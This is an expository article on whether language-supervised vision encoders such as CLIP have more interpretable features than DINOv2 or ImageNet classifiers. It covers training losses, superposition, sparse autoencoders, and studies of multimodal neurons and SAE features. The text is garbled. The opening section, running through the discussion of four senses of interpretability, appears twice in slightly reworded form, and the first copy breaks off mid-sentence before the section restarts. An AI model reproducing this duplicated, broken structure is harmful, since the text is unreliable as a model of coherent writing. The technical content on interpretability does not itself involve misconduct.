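# Concept Interpretability of Language-Supervised and Purely Visual Encoders

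## The three kinds of encoder and what it means for a feature to be interpretable

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that other programs use to classify the image, find similar ones or answer questions about it. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of square patches, convert each patch into a vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. One extra vector, the class token, collects information from the whole image. In ViT-B, a common mid-sized design, each of these vectors has 768 coordinates.

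Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the coordinates stand for. The training signal may come from captions, category labels or the images alone. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the coordinates, or combinations of them, respond to, which may be dogs, stripes or a mixture that has no name. It is reasonable to expect an encoder that learned from words to contain more features that words can describe, but testing this requires care about how the encoders differ and what "interpretable" means.

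### Captions, labels or neither

A language-supervised encoder learns by matching images with their accompanying text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They first had the network predict the words of each caption, found this slow, and settled on an easier task. Given a batch of N images and their N texts, the network has to pick out which text belongs to which image. An image encoder produces a vector $I_j$ for each image and a text encoder a vector $T_j$ for each text, all of length one, so that the inner product of two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way. The loss, which training tries to lower, is

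$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{I_j\cdot T_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{I_k\cdot T_j/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of the right text given the image, and the second is the probability of the right image given the text. The loss falls as the N true pairs move closer together and the N² − N false pairs move apart. CLIP was trained with N = 32,768. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that τ was 0.01 by the end of CLIP's training. At that setting, a text that is 0.1 more similar to the image than another text is about 22,000 times as probable. SigLIP, a later encoder in the same family, classifies each pair separately as matching or not, instead of comparing it with others in the batch.

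Label-supervised encoders are older. Here the usual material is ImageNet, some 1.28 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. The network has one vector $w_c$ for each category, and the loss for an image with encoder output $f$ and correct category $y$ is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot f}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot f}}.$$

This is nearly the same as the first half of CLIP's loss, with category vectors in place of caption vectors. Radford and colleagues use this similarity to classify images into new categories without further training. They pass the category names through the text encoder and use the resulting vectors as the $w_c$, so CLIP is in this sense a classifier with an open-ended list of classes.

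Self-supervised encoders are trained without text or labels in their loss. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called DINO and describes it as self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network of the same design. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a single photograph and distorts their colours. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of slots with no assigned meaning, and training adjusts the student so that its distribution for one crop matches the teacher's for a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are not trained directly but are a slow-moving average of the student's. Since the two networks could match trivially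 by giving every image the same output, Caron and colleagues shift the teacher's outputs so that no one slot dominates, and sharpen them so that they do not become uniform.

DINOv2 keeps this and adds a task on patches. The program hides some patches from the student, which learns to match the teacher's output at the hidden positions. This trains the encoder on what is where in the image, whereas a caption or label applies to the whole image. Human choices still affect DINOv2 through its data. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) assembled 142 million training images by retrieving web pictures that resembled those in curated collections, including ImageNet.

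CLIP, the ImageNet classifier and DINO all minimise a cross-entropy, but their targets come from different sources: a caption, a category that people chose, and another view of the same picture, respectively. Many comparisons set language against pure vision by comparing CLIP with DINOv2. If CLIP's features turn out easier to name, the cause might be language, or it might be any signal that carries human categories, since "mud turtle" and "traffic light" are human concepts whether they appear in a sentence or as class numbers. Only an encoder that learned from labels can help to separate these explanations. Labels are a much more limited signal than captions, though. Caron and colleagues complain that they reduce an image to a single concept from a fixed set, and Radford and colleagues argue that ordinary language can supervise far more concepts than any such set.

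### Neurons and superposition

The obvious place to look for concepts is the single neuron, meaning here one coordinate of an encoder's own activations. A researcher runs a large set of images through the trained encoder, collects those that activate the neuron most, and looks at what they have in common. Sometimes they share a clear concept, but often they don't. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP neurons that are active for things as unrelated as cellphones and rulers. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while those that respond to a single concept are called monosemantic.

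*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a neuron might be polysemantic. It assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is stronger the further the activation extends in that direction. Nothing guarantees that these directions line up with the coordinates. Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately put some pressure on them to line up. The residual stream, the running sum of vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer, puts no such pressure on them, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have an identical network with entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only for the first kind of layer. Many studies of vision encoders also use it for coordinates of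 the residual stream, where a poor score may reflect only the choice of axes.

The second reason is that a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Almost perpendicular directions interfere a little, so one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This is tolerable if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their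 directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. But Elhage and colleagues thought it unclear how much of their result carries over from toy networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents superposition as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

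If concepts are directions that don't line up with neurons, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished encoder, which they leave unchanged. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

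The SAE's own encoder, on the left, computes a list $z$ of feature strengths, much longer than $x$. Its decoder, on the right, rebuilds $x$ by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are the dictionary's directions, each in proportion to its strength. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its strength on each input. Training minimises

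$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the strengths, penalises using many features at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs with 24,576 features on encoders such as CLIP's ViT-B, whose activations have 768 coordinates.

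Three variants recur in the vision studies. They differ mainly in how they make $z$ sparse.

- The ReLU SAE, which Stevens and colleagues use, sets negative strengths to zero and relies on the penalty term for the rest.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and zeroes all others, which removes the need for the penalty and, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, its side effect of shrinking every strength towards zero.
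- The matching-pursuit SAE, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

Suppose an encoder has two neurons and represents three concepts, with phones along the direction (0.8, 0.6), rulers along (0.8, −0.6) and parrots along (−1, 0). Neuron 1 has the value 0.8 for both phones and rulers, so its top images are a mixture of the two. Now suppose a ReLU SAE has these three directions $d_i$ as its dictionary, and its encoder computes $z_i = \text{ReLU}\big((d_i\cdot x - 0.28)/0.72\big)$. The SAE must subtract 0.28, the dot product of the phone and ruler directions, to keep a phone from activating the ruler feature and a ruler from activating the phone feature.

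| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Phone feature | Ruler feature | Parrot feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parrot | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Phone and parrot | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This dictionary reconstructs the first three rows exactly, and the sparsity term explains why training would favour it. The two neuron axes, each taken in both directions, could also rebuild every image without error. But a phone would then need two features with a total strength of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, instead of a single feature along the phone direction with a strength of 1.

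The method fails in the last row, where a phone and a parrot together produce an activation in which the two nearly cancel, so no feature is active. Real spaces have hundreds of dimensions and far less overlap between directions, so the problem is milder there, but the method still depends on concepts seldom occurring together. The features it finds also depend on chance. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained a second SAE on each of six encoders, changing only the random starting point, and looked for each original feature in the new dictionary. They found a reasonably close match for 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. An SAE's dictionary is therefore one of several possible decompositions of the activations, and comparing encoders through SAEs partly compares how well the SAEs worked.

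### Four properties that go by one name

The SAE's loss does not measure whether people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary's directions can be numerous, nearly perpendicular and sparsely used, and still mean nothing to anyone. Whether the features are interpretable is a separate question, which researchers have asked in at least four ways.

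One criterion for interpretability is whether a feature matches a listed concept. People list concepts in advance and label images with them, and a program checks whether the feature is active where the concept is present. Network Dissection (2017) is the model for this approach. A second criterion is whether the feature is monosemantic, which is usually measured by how alike its most activating images are, regardless of what they show. A third is whether it is nameable, meaning that people or a program can give it a short description that fits what activates it. A fourth is how localizable it is, meaning how well a person who has studied some examples can predict where in a new image it will be active.

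A feature can easily be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. Anyone can name a feature that is active on photographs taken at night, and it stands for one thing. But a list of objects and their parts won't include it, and a person asked to click on the spot where it is active can only guess, since the darkness is everywhere. Another feature might be active wherever a thin curved edge meets a shiny surface. After nine examples, a person may click on the right place in a tenth image without having a word for it. Colin and colleagues, who measured both where features are active and what they represent, show real features of both sorts.

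The neuron for phones and rulers is not monosemantic, but it could still pass a check against a list of concepts, as a "ruler" neuron, if it covers enough of the rulers. Colin and colleagues object to Network Dissection partly because it equates agreement with a concept with interpretability. A monosemantic feature could also fail the check, if the one regularity it responds to has no word in any human language. Elhage and colleagues want the notion of a feature to include such cases, and give the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might detect before any chemist understood it.

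There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs of three types on three encoders and three image collections, 27 combinations in all, and scored each in several ways. One score measured how alike a feature's activating images are. Another came closer to nameability: a language model proposed a description of the feature from captions of image patches, then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other patches. The two scores did not track each other. The combination with the best likeness score (0.106) managed only 0.16 on the description score, while the one with the best description score (0.43) had a likeness score of 0.001. I would not lean on these numbers too heavily,

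## The three kinds of encoder and what it means for a feature to be interpretable

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that other programs use to classify the image, find similar ones or answer questions about it. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of square patches, convert each patch into a vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. One extra vector, the class token, collects information from the whole image. In ViT-B, a common mid-sized design, each of these vectors has 768 coordinates.

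Training determines what an encoder's coordinates represent, and the training signal may come from captions, category labels or the images alone. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the coordinates, or combinations of them, respond to, which may be dogs, stripes or some mixture that has no name. It is reasonable to expect an encoder that learned from words to have more features that words can describe, but testing this requires care about how the encoders differ and what "interpretable" means.

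### Captions, labels or neither

A language-supervised encoder learns by matching images with their accompanying text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They first had the network predict the words of each caption, found this slow, and settled on an easier task. Given a batch of N images and their N texts, the network has to pick out which text belongs to which image. An image encoder produces a vector $I_j$ for each image and a text encoder a vector $T_j$ for each text, all of length one, so that the inner product of two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way. The loss, which training tries to lower, is

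$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{I_j\cdot T_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{I_k\cdot T_j/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of the right text given the image, and the second is the probability of the right image given the text. The loss falls as the N true pairs move together and the N² − N false pairs move apart. In CLIP's training, N was 32,768. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that τ was 0.01 by the end of CLIP's training. At that temperature, a text whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable. SigLIP, a later encoder in the same family, is trained to classify each pair separately as matching or not, instead of picking the right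 match from the batch.

Label-supervised encoders are older. Here the usual material is ImageNet, some 1.28 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. The network has one vector $w_c$ for each category, and the loss for an image with encoder output $f$ and correct category $y$ is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot f}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot f}}.$$

This is nearly the first half of CLIP's loss, with category vectors in place of caption vectors. Radford and colleagues use this similarity to classify images into new categories without further training. They pass the category names through the text encoder and use the resulting vectors as the $w_c$, which makes CLIP in effect a classifier with an open-ended list of classes.

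Self-supervised encoders use neither text nor labels in their loss. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presents DINO, a method it describes as self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network of the same design. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a single photograph and distorts their colours. The student processes all the crops, while the teacher processes only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of slots with no assigned meaning, and training adjusts the student so that its distribution for one crop matches the teacher's for a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's and are not trained separately. To stop the two networks from matching simply by giving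 every image the same output, DINO shifts the teacher's outputs so that no one slot dominates and sharpens them so that they do not become uniform.

DINOv2 keeps this and adds a task that hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions. This teaches the encoder what is where in an image, whereas a caption or label applies to the whole image. Human choices still enter DINOv2 through its data. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023, *DINOv2*) assembled 142 million training images by retrieving web pictures that resembled those in curated collections, including ImageNet.

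CLIP, the ImageNet classifier and DINO all minimise a cross-entropy, but the target comes from a caption for CLIP, a category that people chose for the classifier, and another view of the same picture for DINO. Both captions and class labels carry human concepts, such as "mud turtle" and "traffic light". Some comparisons nevertheless use only CLIP and DINOv2 to contrast language with pure vision. If CLIP's features turn out easier to name than DINOv2's, the cause might be language, or it might be any signal that carries human categories. Only an encoder that learned from labels can help to distinguish these explanations, although labels carry much less information than captions. Caron and colleagues object that labels often reduce an image to a single concept from a fixed set, and Radford and colleagues argue that ordinary language can supervise far more concepts.

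### Neurons and superposition

The obvious place to look for concepts is the single neuron, meaning here one coordinate of an encoder's own activations. A researcher runs a large set of images through the trained encoder, collects those that activate the neuron most, and looks at what they have in common. A neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic, but often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes CLIP neurons that are active for things as unrelated as cellphones and rulers.

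Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, base their explanation of polysemantic neurons on the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. These directions need not line up with the coordinates. Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately encourage alignment somewhat, but the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer, does not. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have an equivalent network with different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only for layers that encourage alignment. Many studies of vision encoders also use it for coordinates of the residual stream, where a poor interpretability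 score may reflect only the choice of axes.

Even with well-chosen axes, there may be more concepts than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to represent the extra concepts, which is called superposition. The directions then interfere a little, so one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This is tolerable if concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most images. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a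 pentagon.

If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over from toy networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents superposition as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions that don't line up with neurons, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished encoder, which they leave unchanged. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

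$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The SAE's own encoder, on the left, computes a list $z$ of feature strengths, usually much longer than $x$; σ is a nonlinear function that differs between variants. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds $x$ by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are the dictionary's directions, each in proportion to its strength. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its strength on each input. In the basic version, training minimises

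$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the strengths, penalises using many features at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on a CLIP ViT-B, whose activations have 768 coordinates.

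The vision studies mostly use one of these variants:

- The ReLU SAE, which Stevens and colleagues use, sets negative strengths to zero and relies on the penalty term for the rest.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and zeroes all others, which removes the need for the penalty and, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, its side effect of shrinking every strength towards zero.
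- The matching-pursuit SAE, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

For example, suppose an encoder has two neurons and represents three concepts, with phones along the direction (0.8, 0.6), rulers along (0.8, −0.6) and parrots along (−1, 0). Neuron 1 has the value 0.8 for both phones and rulers, so its top images are a mixture of the two. Suppose also that a ReLU SAE has these three directions $d_i$ as its dictionary, and its encoder computes $z_i = \text{ReLU}\big((d_i\cdot x - 0.28)/0.72\big)$. The SAE has to subtract 0.28, the dot product of the phone and ruler directions, so that neither concept activates the other's feature.

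| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Phone feature | Ruler feature | Parrot feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parrot | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Phone and parrot | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This dictionary reconstructs the first three rows without error. The two neuron axes, taken in both directions, could also reconstruct every image without error, but training would favour this dictionary because of the sparsity term. With the neuron axes, a phone needs two features with a total strength of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, instead of one feature with a strength of 1 along the phone direction.

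The method fails in the last row, where a phone and a parrot together produce an activation in which the two partly cancel, and no feature is active. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions and much less overlap between directions, so this should be less of a problem there, but the method still depends on few concepts being present at once. The learned features also depend on the random seed. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained a second SAE on each of six encoders, changing only the seed, and looked for each original feature in the new dictionary. They found a reasonably close match for 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. An SAE's dictionary is therefore one of several possible decompositions of the activations, and comparing encoders through SAEs partly measures how well the SAEs worked.

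### Four properties that go by one name

The SAE's loss does not measure whether people can understand its features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be large, sparsely used and made up of nearly perpendicular directions that mean nothing to anyone. Whether the features are interpretable is a separate question, which researchers have asked in at least four ways.

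A feature can be interpretable in four senses. The first is that it matches a concept on a list drawn up in advance. People label images with the listed concepts, and a program checks whether the feature is active where the concept is present. Network Dissection (2017) is the model for this method. The second is that the feature is monosemantic, which researchers can estimate by measuring how similar its most activating images are, without asking what they show. The third is that it is nameable, meaning that people or a program can give it a short description that fits what activates it. The fourth is that it is localizable, to the extent that a person who has studied some examples can predict where in a new image it will be active.

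A feature can easily be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. A feature that is active on photographs taken at night is easy to name and stands for one thing, but it won't be on a list of objects and their parts. A person asked to click on the spot where it is active can only guess, because the darkness is everywhere. If a feature is active wherever a thin curved edge meets a shiny surface, a person who has seen nine examples may well click on the right place in a tenth image and still have no word for what they clicked on. Colin and colleagues, who measured how well people could tell both where a feature is active and what it represents, show real features of both sorts.

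The neuron for phones and rulers could match "ruler" on a list of concepts if it covers enough of the rulers, even though it isn't monosemantic. Colin and colleagues object to Network Dissection partly because it treats agreement with a concept as interpretability. Conversely, a feature might respond to exactly one regularity that no human language has a word for. Elhage and colleagues want the notion of a feature to include such cases, for example a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might detect before any chemist understood it.

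Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on three encoders and three image collections, and computed several scores for each of the 27 combinations. One score measured how alike a feature's activating images are. Another was closer to measuring nameability: a language model wrote a description of the feature from captions of image patches, then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other patches. The two scores often disagreed. The combination with the highest likeness score (0.106) had a description score of only 0.16, while the one with the highest description score (0.43) had a likeness score of 0.001. Part of this disagreement may come from SAEs that never separated the concepts, since all the likeness scores were low and the ReLU SAEs had about half of their features active at a time,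 which is hardly sparse.

### The two hypotheses

The Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana look nothing alike, but their captions are both likely to mention Brazil. The text encoder can therefore place the captions near each other, and CLIP's loss then draws both images towards the same region. A direction that represents Brazil helps to lower this loss. DINO's loss only compares crops of the same photograph, so it does not draw the two images together in this way. This reasoning underlies the hypothesis that text makes features more abstract and easier to name by pushing visually different images of one concept together. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that is active on both the flag and the pavement but found no reliable counterpart in DINOv2, and they attribute the difference to language supervision.

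The rival hypothesis is that text adds nothing that labels or the statistics of images do not already supply. Labels also draw together all photographs of a category, however different they look. Training on images alone can also place pictures of the same category close together, even though nothing in the loss identifies the category. Caron and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by letting the most similar training images vote on the category. This method was correct 74.5% of the time with a small vision transformer that DINO had trained without labels, compared with 79.8% for the same architecture trained with labels.

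Released language-supervised encoders have often trained on far more images than the self-supervised ones they are compared with, which also complicates the comparison. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training CLIP and DINO on the same images. CLIP still grouped images more by object type and by any text visible in them, while DINO grouped them more by colour and style. This favours the text hypothesis for whole embeddings, but it doesn't show whether individual features are easier to name. The comparison also included no label-supervised encoder, so it cannot separate the effect of language from that of human categories in general.

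If text supervision makes features more interpretable, language-supervised encoders should do better than both other kinds, even when the training images are the same, and their lead should be largest on concepts that no label list contains, such as countries or events. If the rival explanation is right, the lead should vanish once the images match, or label-supervised encoders should do equally well. The prediction also depends on which of the four properties one measures. Text could make features more nameable but not more localizable, or even make them less localizable, since a caption isn't tied to any place in the picture. Oquab and colleagues warn that captions only approximate what an image contains and that pixel-level detail may be lost. A Brazil feature might even count as less monosemantic than a feature for red flags if similarity is measured by appearance. And when the probing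 images come from ImageNet, as they often do in this work, an encoder trained on ImageNet's own labels has an advantage.

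## What researchers found by inspecting individual features

The claim that text gives an encoder more abstract features dates to at least March 2021, when a team at OpenAI examined CLIP's neurons one at a time. Later studies used different encoders and methods for finding features, but they still rely on a researcher to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what they have in common.

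### Neurons for Spider-Man and Australia

In 2005, neuroscientists described human neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one particular person, such as Halle Berry. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They concentrated on the last convolutional layer of a CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network, an older design than the vision transformer. Neuron 244 in that layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". They contrast it with neuron 483 of Inception v1, an earlier network trained to classify ImageNet images, which responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

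For each neuron, the team looked at the images that activated it most, and at the English words that did so when printed as pictures. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. They found neurons for emotions, religions, holidays, art styles and regions of the world. Every CLIP model they examined had an Australia neuron, but not all had one for the United Kingdom. By a fairly conservative definition, about 4% of the neurons were regional.

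Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons by eye. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. The interpretable share is high for raw neurons, but there is no matching sample from an encoder trained without text, so we can't conclude that training with text caused it.

For a few neurons, the team looked at more than the top images. They collected about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. An "East Africa" neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common,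 had mostly to do with the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A name based only on the top images would therefore fit a small part of this neuron's behaviour. The same could be true of most of the features described below, since researchers usually name them from their top images.

CLIP may have such neurons because its image encoder is trained to match a text encoder. Goh and colleagues point out that language models learn abstract topics, so if the two encoders have to produce matching vectors, either the text encoder lacks those topics or the image encoder develops visual counterparts. Goh and colleagues also looked at an experimental version of CLIP that learned by predicting the words of captions instead of matching captions to images, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that the captions matter more than the training loss.

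However, the contrast with Inception v1 is weak evidence for this explanation. The two networks differ in design and training images as well as in supervision, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain similar, undiscovered neurons. Part of the contrast also comes from CLIP's ability to read. Captions presumably often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so recognising those words helps CLIP, while an ImageNet classifier has little use for them. A neuron that is active for both a spider and the word "spider" may therefore reflect this ability as much as a more abstract idea of spiders.

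Training on text may even make some neurons less monosemantic. Goh and colleagues describe one neuron that is active for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. They don't rule out coincidence, but an encoder seems unlikely to group these three without having learned from words.

### Captions compared with class labels

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, made a broader comparison, between vision transformers trained as CLIP and vision transformers trained as classifiers. They, too, combined feature visualisation with real images. Starting from random noise, their program looks for the image

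$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{p}A_{p}\big(a_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(a_k(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $A_p$ is the neuron's activation at patch $p$, and each $a_k$ is a random distortion that shifts the image, changes its colours and adds noise. TV is the total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, so subtracting it discourages speckled images. The distortions keep the program from settling on a pattern that works only at one exact position or colour. After 400 steps, the researchers set the result beside the ImageNet images that activate the same neuron most.

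The results depended heavily on which neurons were inspected. Each block of a ViT-B has a feed-forward part that expands the 768 coordinates to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses them again. Neurons in the expanded layer gave recognisable pictures, but the same method applied to the 768-coordinate vectors that the attention layers use gave mostly high-frequency patterns that nobody could interpret. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to too many features sharing too few coordinates, which is the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues would also expect neurons in the expanded layer to line up with concepts to some extent.

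In the tenth layer of a CLIP transformer, Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron whose synthetic image resembles skulls beside tombstones. The real images that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Another neuron's synthetic image shows a disco ball, and its real images show boomboxes, a record player, recording equipment and a performer. The researchers call these neurons "morbidity" and "music", and report that neurons in ImageNet classifiers respond to single objects or common backgrounds instead. They argue that CLIP needs some higher-level way to organise what it recognises because the space of possible captions is far larger than a list of 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier has no obvious reason to group a skeleton with a weapon, as they belong to different classes.

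I find the morbidity and music neurons more convincing than some of the others.

Their top images look unlike one another, so a shared topic is the natural explanation. A third CLIP neuron is active for photographs taken from a height, and Ghiasi and colleagues connect it with the phrase "from above" in captions. But such photographs have a recognisable layout, which an encoder could learn from images alone. For another neuron, the synthetic image showed a crowd of people, but the real images suggested that the neuron responds to many copies of any object. The synthetic image alone would have led researchers to misname the neuron.

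These are all selected examples. The figure for morbidity and music shows seven of the ten most activating images for each neuron, and Ghiasi and colleagues don't count how many neurons of either kind each encoder has. CLIP's training images were also different from the classifiers' and far more varied. The comparison includes no self-supervised encoder, so it doesn't show how training with captions or labels compares with training on images alone.

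### Brazil and accidents in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, using SAE features instead of neurons. They recorded image patch activations at layer 11 of 12 while each encoder processed ImageNet, and trained one SAE per encoder on 100 million of these activations. They tried several learning rates and sparsity penalties, and chose among them by inspecting the resulting features. This is a reasonable way to get a useful tool, but it means that the researchers' sense of what looks interpretable influenced the SAEs before the comparison began.

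Their tool for finding features starts from a picture in which the user highlights some patches $P$. The program computes the strength $z_i(x_p)$ of every SAE feature $i$ at every highlighted patch $p$ and adds these up:

$$s_i=\sum_{p\in P} z_i(x_p).$$

The tool then takes the features with the largest totals and shows the ImageNet images that activate each one most. Stevens and colleagues don't explain how they chose the "closest" DINOv2 feature to a given CLIP feature, but an obvious way to do it with this tool is to highlight patches in images that activate the CLIP feature and see which DINOv2 features have the largest totals.

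They name four CLIP features as examples of abstraction, and show a DINOv2 counterpart for two of them.

| Concept | CLIP feature | Active on | Closest DINOv2 feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6909 | Rio de Janeiro, the flag, the Copacabana pavement; not Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag | 9823, active on the Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images are lamps |
| Accidents | 20652 | Car and plane crashes, cartoon crashes, damaged metal | 9762, active on only some of the examples |
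| Germany | 13871 | The Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols; not the Belgian flag | None |
| United States | 7622 | American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington; not a portrait of Louis XIV | None |

CLIP's accident feature is perhaps the most striking, because it covers both photographs of wrecked cars and cartoons of collisions, which have so little in common in their pixels. In DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues found features for particular visual aspects of accidents, such as crumpled metal, but none that covered both photographs and cartoons. They conclude that language supervision guides CLIP towards abstractions that hold across visual styles, while DINOv2 learns more specific features tied to a style.

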